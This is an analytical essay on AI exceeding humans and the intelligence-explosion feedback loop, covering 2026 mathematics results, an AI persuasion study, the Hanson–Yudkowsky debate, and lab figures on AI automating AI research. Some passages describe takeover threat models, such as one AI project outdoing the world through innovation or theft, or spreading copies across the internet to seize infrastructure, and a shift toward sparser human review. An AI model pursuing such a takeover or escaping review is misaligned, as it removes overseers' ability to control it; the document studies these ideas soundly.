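The 2026 results in mathematics are the most direct evidence that machines can exceed the best humans at something intellectually hard. Experts had worked on many of the problems for decades, and a computer can check the answers.

One of the clearest cases is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had found faster methods, but the exponent always grew in proportion to *n*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Many researchers have since used their proposal, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as a starting assumption when studying which other problems are hard.

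The exponential time hypothesis is false. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result. Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

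Fourteen million tokens is very roughly 10 million words. A person typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about a year and a half to write that much. Complexity theorists have surely spent far longer than that on 3-SAT since 1999, so the volume of work doesn't explain the result. The result looks like evidence of better ideas, at least in this field. One reason for caution is that few people may have been trying to refute the hypothesis, because so much research relied on it.

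Humans could understand the proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that two researchers had already posted simpler proofs, and that the new method gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. It also doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. A mind can therefore be far better than ours at finding mathematical truths without giving us algorithms that run faster in practice.

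The refutation followed OpenAI's release, earlier in October, of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it was given more than 3,700. Such a low success rate is compatible with great ability, because people had failed to solve these problems, but part of the total came from attempting so many.

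The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November is the most famous result, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that it proves the right statement and running it through several independent checking programs. According to Quanta Magazine, as summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

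Nobody yet knows how much of the Riemann proof consists of new ideas. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. That is more than a typical specialist masters, so breadth of knowledge may be one way the AI was better. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is writing a version for human readers. The draft on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

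### Where faster search was not enough

In the search for high-rank elliptic curves, AI has done very well without a new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. Mathematicians do not know whether ranks have an upper limit, so they look for curves with ever higher ones. The record rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell, who both know the field well, used a fairly simple prompt to get curves of rank at least 30 and 31 from Claude within days, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*.

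Progress then slowed. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, by 19 November researchers had used AI to help search about 10 billion billion curves and had found three of rank at least 32. All the new curves came from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the three, had half expected that some unpublished method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks would produce a new record every week. No such method appeared, and nobody seems to have a hint of one.

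Faster minds and more minds are enough to explain the new records. Settling whether ranks have a limit would take better minds, and AI has so far done no better than people on that question. This doesn't show that intelligence can't exceed the human level, because people have not found the missing idea either. It shows that an enormous increase in searching can bring only a small advance when everyone is using the same method.

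Fortnow expects something similar for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted in December, he predicts that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months. If so, Fortnow would need to be confident that people would not solve the problem in hundreds of years, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence.

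The reader has a point, and recent predictions about AI and mathematics have been poor. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But Fortnow's objection is about missing steps rather than how long progress will take, and a long list of solved problems cannot show that those steps are within reach.

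### Persuasion

Persuasion is a useful contrast because there is no proof to check, and success depends on other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

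The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

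Much of the AIs' lead came from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply of 54 words, while the AIs wrote 294 words and began almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against the AI that had beaten them. Under these limits, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the study is good evidence that AI can exceed humans by being faster, but at the debaters' own pace the AI was only as good as some of the best humans.

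The AIs' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that improving a mind in isolation makes no sense. In the summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet treats the brain as one piece of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He holds that human intelligence lies mostly in our civilisation rather than in our heads, and that we are currently limited by our environment rather than our brains. He added that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself, a passage Mind Matters (2018) quotes with approval.

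The point about billions of failures is weak because almost none of those people tried, and none had an electronic computer before the 1940s. The loop also doesn't need one person to succeed alone, since a company of people and machines could carry it out together.

Chollet's point about culture is much stronger, and the 2026 results partly support it. The model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis had learned from human writing, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works. But AI systems can absorb far more of that culture than any person can. Lacking an environment didn't hold the model back either, because mathematics hardly requires one. Complexity theorists had the same literature and plenty of computers, so the difference in this case seems to lie in the mind rather than the environment. His argument holds up better in fields such as medicine, where even a brilliant mind has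 to wait for experimental results.

### How much room a task leaves

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They think it is more useful to compare AI with people who have good tools than with unaided people. They also argue that tasks like chess, where machines can far outperform people, are fairly rare. In many other tasks, chance or the nature of the task limits what anyone can achieve, and trained people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

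A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. The evidence on persuasion doesn't go that far. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policy and donations of up to £1 to a well-known charity, not whether people could be persuaded to harm themselves. The tie when the AI wrote at human speed is even consistent with a limit on how persuasive a short message can be. But the study does count against the broader claim that AI can do only slightly better than trained people, because in ordinary use nobody makes an AI write slowly.

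Narayanan gave a stronger version of this claim in an interview for the EFF, a digital rights organisation, saying that no "magic piece of text" will persuade you of something you never wanted to believe. Yet among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. They had a conversation rather than reading a single text, and they may not have felt strongly, but the difference is large for a conversation of about 15 minutes.

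Mathematics now looks more like chess than like forecasting. An expert produced the Riemann proof by working with Claude for months, so the comparison with people who have tools still fits that case. The comparison is a poor fit for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the tool found the central idea by itself.

Success in mathematics doesn't necessarily carry over to everyday work. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Neither date has arrived, but in late 2026 robots are clumsy and AI systems present guesses with confidence, which is consistent with the prediction of continued failures.

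Narayanan gave another reason to doubt that AI will do much better than human professionals. He said doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered, not by how fast they think. This is a good reason to expect little from an AI that only applies existing knowledge, but a weaker one if AI also does research, since each discovery raises the limit for both doctors and machines.

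## The argument that the feedback loop is already running

Good's argument begins with a machine that far surpasses every human. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the programmer Tim Tyler argues that the feedback loop has been running for a very long time and did not need such a machine to start it. Gradualists such as Tyler think the loop strengthens by degrees. If they are right, the first machine smarter than the smartest humans would be one more step in a process already under way.

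### Tyler's argument

Tyler's complaint is that Good drew a line where there is no natural boundary. His argument has four steps:

1. An intelligence explosion doesn't logically require an ultraintelligent machine. It requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, the procedure by which it works.
2. Such a system already exists, in the form of people and machines working together. Tyler calls it "the man-machine symbiosis".
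3. Machines already do much of the work of designing machines.
4. They will take over the rest gradually, so humans will not suddenly drop out of the loop.

The third step rests on familiar facts about engineering. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. When Tyler started programming, he wrote everything in machine code, the raw instructions a processor follows, and spent much of his time making programs fit into 32K of memory. High-level languages later took over most of that work. Other software finds errors, runs tests and rearranges code to make it easier to maintain. Tyler counts all of this as programming by machines.

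AI systems have also helped improve AI directly for some time. Ord mentions one that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and another that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Neither was anywhere near human level overall. These cases support Tyler's first step better than his own examples, such as the compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which isn't intelligent in any ordinary sense.

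For the fourth step, Tyler thinks progress probably won't leap ahead once slow humans are out of the way. By then machines will be writing most of the code anyway, and people will want to keep reviewing it for a while. As they gain confidence, they will review it less often.

Suppose an AI takes an hour to make an improvement and a human review takes 24 hours. If people review every improvement, each one takes 25 hours. If they review every tenth, the average falls to 3.4 hours, and if they review every hundredth, to about an hour and a quarter. The pace rises twentyfold without any single leap, as Tyler expects, provided that people relax the reviews slowly. Tyler's fourth step is therefore a prediction about how cautious people will be. A company that went from reviewing everything to reviewing one improvement in a hundred within a week would get almost the whole speed-up in that week.

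Tyler also anticipates the objection that the explosion can't have started yet because humans design today's machines and individual humans are not getting smarter. He calls this a fallacy, arguing that networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and that both the networks and the machines are improving. He also claims that brain-computer interfaces, Yudkowsky's example of a future technology that would close the loop, have existed for decades in the form of keyboards, mice, eyes and hands.

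Tyler traces the process back to the first brains, which let animals simulate actions before taking them. He quotes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago. Moravec estimated that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. At that rate, robot controllers would go through as many doublings in 37 to 74 years as nervous systems did in 550 million. The comparison is rough because brain size is not the same as processing power. But if this is all one process, it has sped up by a factor of about ten million, so its long history is a poor reason to expect the next stage to be slow.

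### Engelbart's attempt to speed up the loop

Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse, had already built a research programme on a similar idea. In 1962 he described human ability as the product of a system made up of a person and the language, tools and methods that person has learned to use. On this view, people have always been augmented, and engineers can set out to improve the system.

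Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. A group of four to six people would build tools to make themselves better programmers, then use those tools to build better tools. He expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement. If they were not obvious after about a year, he thought the group should turn to more scientific methods. He also imagined a future user who reported that three people with such a system were perhaps ten times as effective as three without it.

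Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which began with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to improve a set of tools in secret, use them to improve one another, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that sometimes a group of them improves together especially quickly. But such bursts usually run out, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

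Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart came closest to trying the UberTool plan, although he never suggested that his team might take over the world. He saw long before most people what computers could do, and he had a skilled team. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

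Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. One project that lost its funding can't prove this, but Engelbart's ideas did eventually spread as Hanson describes. Many companies developed them over decades, and the benefits went to the whole economy rather than to Engelbart's team.

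### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had a different explanation, that Engelbart's tools did not help with the most important part of the work. People notice themselves typing and rearranging text, but they can't observe the brain processes that come up with good sentences and arguments, so they underestimate how much those processes contribute. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, a word processor that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive.

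Hanson found this hard to believe and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that even 50% would not be impressive unless it led to further gains. He compared it to a compiler that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

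More generally, the reply is that tools and institutions improved while inventors' brains stayed much the same. No software had ever turned an average user into another Engelbart. On this view, the older feedback loop was never fully closed, because its output did not improve its most important input, the human brain.

Tyler is right that the ability of the whole system is what matters, and that it has grown enormously with no change in the brain. A chip company that lost its computers would be unable to design its next processor, a much bigger effect than 2%. Yudkowsky conceded some of this a day later, when he wrote that some of the ways computers improve computers "verge on being repeatable". But Yudkowsky is right that the unchanged brain can hold back the rest of the system. If engineers have to think of each new design themselves, better tools get them to the next hard decision sooner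 but do little to help them make it.

If a loop is closed only when every necessary part improves, no AI company has a closed loop either, because each depends on chip factories and power stations that it does not run. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the debate about machines that build copies of themselves. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. If self-replication comes in degrees, self-improvement probably does too.

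Yudkowsky's objection to Engelbart's tools also applies less and less to current AI. The model that found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT did the kind of inventing that users of a word processor have to do themselves. The 2022 matrix multiplication result shows that AI could start doing some of this work before it surpassed the best humans. Yudkowsky's reply explains well why the older loop was weak, but it does not show that the loop needs a starting event.

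### How much of the design work machines do

The software engineer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion than Tyler's from similar facts. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam's 2010 argument that self-improving superintelligences already exist and have not led to runaway growth. At Intel, for example, engineers use computers to design faster processors, which then run better design software. Yet Naam observed that growth at Intel and Google had slowed as the companies got larger. He thought that in the real world, negative feedback tends to slow positive feedback.

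Naam measured growth by figures such as revenue and staff, which are poor measures of how fast the technology improved. Chips did improve exponentially for decades, but Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, as in agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken far more research labour over time. So the loop at Intel was real, but it depended on growing human effort. The example is good evidence about loops in which people do most of the design, but much weaker evidence about what happens when machines do it.

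Chan and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They accept that past technologies had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. They suggest that AI may now differ in how much it contributes to its next generation. As AI takes over more of the research, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the work.

Suppose it takes 100 days to design the next generation of a technology. If machines do 10 days of the work and people do the other 90, machines that are twice as fast save 5 days, and the project takes 95. If machines do 90 days of the work, the same improvement saves 45 days, nine times as many, and the project takes 55. A loop that has run for decades without accelerating could therefore start to accelerate as machines do more of the work, even though nothing new has been added to it.

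Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes a feedback loop that is running, as some version is today, from one strong enough to sustain itself.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on its July 2025 expert workshop, describes disagreement about how strong the loop will get. Some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration may follow, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both could be right, because such tools can still end up doing most of the research work.

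### One project against the whole economy

A stronger feedback loop might benefit everyone at about the same time, or it might let one project race ahead. Hanson has argued for years that the second outcome, which he calls a "local" intelligence explosion, is unlikely. He describes it in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful new design for an AI system and keeps it secret. The AI then gets so good at innovation or theft that within days to months it outdoes the rest of the world combined.

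Hanson thinks this resembles the plot of a comic book about a supervillain, and he lists fifteen reasons to doubt it. In sixty years of AI research, he writes, the high-level design of a system has made only a modest difference to how well it works. He thinks brains resemble cities and economies, in which many good details matter more than the overall plan. He also argues that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that most economic progress does not come from basic research. The list is very compressed. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his assertions less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed.

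The case is most persuasive on size. A project with a thousandth of the world economy's resources has to double them about ten times to catch up. If it doubles them every year while the economy grows by 3%, it catches up in a little over ten years, and everyone else has plenty of time to copy it. If it doubles them every hour, it catches up in about ten hours. Hanson cited doubling in an hour as an example of what he found hardest to believe in Yudkowsky's position, because other teams would have no time to react.

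How far a project gets ahead also depends on how well it keeps its secrets. Hanson observed that farming and industry gave their first adopters a much smaller advantage than some earlier innovations, such as the beginning of life, which left no trace of any rival form. He thought the main reason was that information leaked more easily.

Yudkowsky accepted much of this for ordinary companies. A team that produces 1% of the progress it uses gets little from its own inventions, since a 50% improvement in its productivity adds only 0.5% to its overall rate of progress. To pull ahead, it would have to do most of the work behind its progress itself. He thought an AI could do this because it could replace the outside world's thinking as well as its tools.

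In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik sides with Hanson. He had leaned towards Yudkowsky's view until a friend challenged it in 2014, and he came to expect a "soft" take-off, in which many parts of society change together as AI improves in small steps. His main reason is that intelligence needs resources. Even a theoretically perfect algorithm would be useless without enormous computing power or clever approximations, and in his experience the data used to train a system matters more than the algorithm. If progress depends on hardware and data, a single insight won't put one project far ahead of the others.

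Tomasik is also convinced by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a superpower by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and capital. Hall argues that it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most people do. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he described another feedback loop. Once AI clearly works, it attracts money and talent, which produce better results and attract more money. He compared this to aviation, which went from a hobby for eccentrics to scheduled international flights within about two decades.

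Hall's prediction has held up well, but this weakens Hanson's argument. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies now spend more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The projects most likely to benefit from a strong loop are therefore large and well funded. Hanson's arguments make it hard to believe that a lone genius in a basement could set off an intelligence explosion, but they are much less reassuring about a company that already has thousands of researchers and some of the world's largest data centres.

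Tomasik favors the soft take-off view but still sees dangers. He allows that a government might take over AI development and keep its advances secret. Even in a soft take-off, he expects that humans will eventually be unable to keep up with the speed of AI thinking. He also thinks that an AI with human-level intelligence might be able to take control of human infrastructure, even without a foom, if it could spread copies of itself across the internet.

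### Recent versions

The gradualist view has since found supporters at the companies that build AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". He reasoned that existing tools would help researchers find new insights and build better AI systems. This differed from an AI rewriting its own code without human help, but he called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He described a second loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and expected a third, in which robots build more robots.

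By the following summer he was claiming that "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said we were only in its foothills. People who run AI companies have an obvious interest in others believing that something momentous has begun and will be pleasant to live through. Axios also noted that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. This is roughly what Tyler's account predicts for a loop that machines are gradually taking over.

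Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give a more theoretical version of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains, and they reject the picture of a single enormous mind that improves itself in isolation. Language let each generation build on what others had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand what the accounting system did for the economy.

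Evans and colleagues see AI as the next stage in this sequence. People already work in shifting combinations with AI agents, and an agent can copy itself, divide up a task and merge the results. They also cite their own research on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which found that the models' written reasoning resembled a debate between several points of view. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models got better at hard problems. So they conclude that the intelligence explosion "is already here".

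The history that Evans and colleagues give is a good answer to the claim that nothing important changed while the brain stayed the same. The evidence about reasoning models supports a narrower point, suggesting that argument helps a machine think, as it helps people. But a debate inside one model still takes place on one company's computers. Even a thousand cooperating copies, which would be a society in Evans and colleagues' sense, could all have the same owner.

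### Three separate claims

Gradualists often combine the claim that the loop is already running with the claims that it will strengthen gradually and that its gains will be spread across many actors. The writers above do not all make these claims in the same form.

| | Already running | Gradual | Spread across many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler | Yes, since the first brains | Yes | Yes, across a whole civilisation |
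| Hanson | Yes, tools have long improved tools | Usually, with at most three big exceptions | Yes |
| Tomasik | Technology has long fed on itself | Probably | Probably, unless a government keeps it secret |
| Altman | Yes | Yes, "one smooth curve" | A goal rather than a forecast |
| Evans and colleagues | Yes | They call the current change a "step-change" | Yes |

The case for the first claim is strong, because machines have helped to design machines for decades and AI now helps to design AI. The loop can start without an ultraintelligent machine, so the absence of one doesn't show that the loop hasn't begun. This doesn't refute Good's conditional argument, because an ultraintelligent machine could still design better ones if somebody built it.

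The second claim is weaker because "gradual" can mean either without jumps or slow. Suppose a technology takes eight years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Its progress could be smooth, yet the tenth doubling would take less than six days. Altman's remark that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" is true of an ordinary exponential, which has a constant doubling time. But he also suggests that AI might let people do a decade's research in a year or even a month, which would shorten the doubling time. His essay gives a reason to expect no obvious break in the curve, but it doesn't show that people will have time to adjust.

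How fast a process seems also depends on the observer. Tomasik argues that human evolution was itself a soft take-off, since no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. That is true, but the gradual pace made little difference to the species that humans overtook. Yudkowsky made the same observation during the debate, writing that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, but it does not seem fast to us because we are the ones doing it. He proposed reserving the word "foom" for things that are very fast relative to the speaker. By that standard, the explosion that worries Yudkowsky could still be ahead, although Tyler's has been going on for hundreds of millions of years.

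As for the third claim, gains that are spread out can still be fast. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents an economic model in which discoveries and automation in one field can raise the productivity of research in others, while higher output funds more research. Under some conditions, these loops together make growth faster than exponential, even though no single field has to drive it. Conversely, one company could own all the best AI systems and still improve them slowly because new ideas had become too hard to find.

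## How much AI now speeds up AI research

People argued about the feedback loop for decades without being able to measure it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The figures leave little doubt that AI now does a large part of the work, but it is much less clear how much this has sped up AI progress.

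### Anthropic's figures

Before Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its production codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of merged lines to Claude. Claude's real share is probably higher, because the attribution has gaps and automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

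Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day, because engineers could have Claude write a high share of their code and still produce no more than before. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality.

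A third figure bears more directly on the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues cite measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to these, AI completed 26% of R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. This covers research as well as programming. But the percentage depends on how one divides research into tasks and weighs their importance, and people were still more closely involved in about three quarters of the work.

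In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

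Anthropic's tests of Claude show a large gap between carrying out research and directing it. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. The size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

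Another test compared AI models' judgement with that of researchers. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so this result doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the AI would have the better idea in about 42% of cases.

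Claude has also run one research project almost by itself. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

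### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the working time of the company's AI agents with that of its human researchers. The company counts every eight hours of agent running time as one "agent-workday". Before June 2026, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays across the research organisation. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

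This isn't the same as having three extra researchers for every existing one, because an agent might finish in an hour what takes a person a day, or spend a day on something nobody needed. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that researchers find the agents worth using. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. But "researcher" here includes managers and people who maintain computer systems, and staff do not pay these bills themselves.

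In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers also had much more computing power by then, so AI was not the only cause. OpenAI gives a more convincing example of time saved. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because coding agents had become good at fixing such problems.

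OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

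### Why more code is not the same as faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding an experiment and four hours planning it and studying the results. If AI makes the coding instant, the researcher can spend all eight hours on the rest and finish two experiments a day, which doubles both the progress and the amount of code. However fast the AI gets, the amount of code can't rise eightfold unless people also write more code per experiment.

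So an eightfold rise means something else changed too. Researchers may be using code to replace other work, for instance by testing an idea they would once have thought about for a week. Or much of the new code may be worth little. Thomas Kwa of METR modelled this trade-off in several ways and concluded that the eightfold rise implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if new code is as valuable as old. In the version METR (2026) published in July, productivity rises by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

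The proviso may well be false. AI-written code may need twice as many lines to do the same job. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Kwa also says researchers might produce useless code because programming with AI is fun.

Even valuable work can make AI's speed-up look larger than it is if nobody would have done that work without AI. Claude fixed over 800 bugs at Anthropic in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the company didn't save four years. METR (2026) tried to account for this in a survey that asked AI users separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced. Someone who writes ten reports in the time one used to take works ten times as fast, but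 produces little more value if nobody reads the other nine.

Experiments are a good check on such estimates, because people can badly misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

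Those tools are now far out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with results more favourable to AI, though it probably still underestimated AI's effect. Some developers had come to expect so much from AI that they were unwilling to risk working without it, so the study tended to miss the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably also the people who used it most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. The original trial is no longer a good guide to how much AI helps, but it still gives good reason to distrust a poll in which staff estimate their own output.

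Benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench, a standard programming test, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and counts the fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The best models now get close to the maximum score. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a March 2026 paper by Parker Whitfill and three colleagues, found that the people who maintain such projects would reject many of these fixes (a PR is a proposed change to the code). A fix can pass every test and still be confusing, badly written or harmful to another part of the program. Anthropic's main figures avoid this particular problem because they count only code the company accepted. But people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and the company reports that human review has become a new bottleneck.

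### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is meant to measure what AI can do without relying on people's impressions of their own work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The headline figure is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

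The horizon originally doubled about every seven months, growing a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that among models released since 2024, it has doubled about every three and a half months, growing more than tenfold a year. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The horizon of its own models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that, doubling about every three months.

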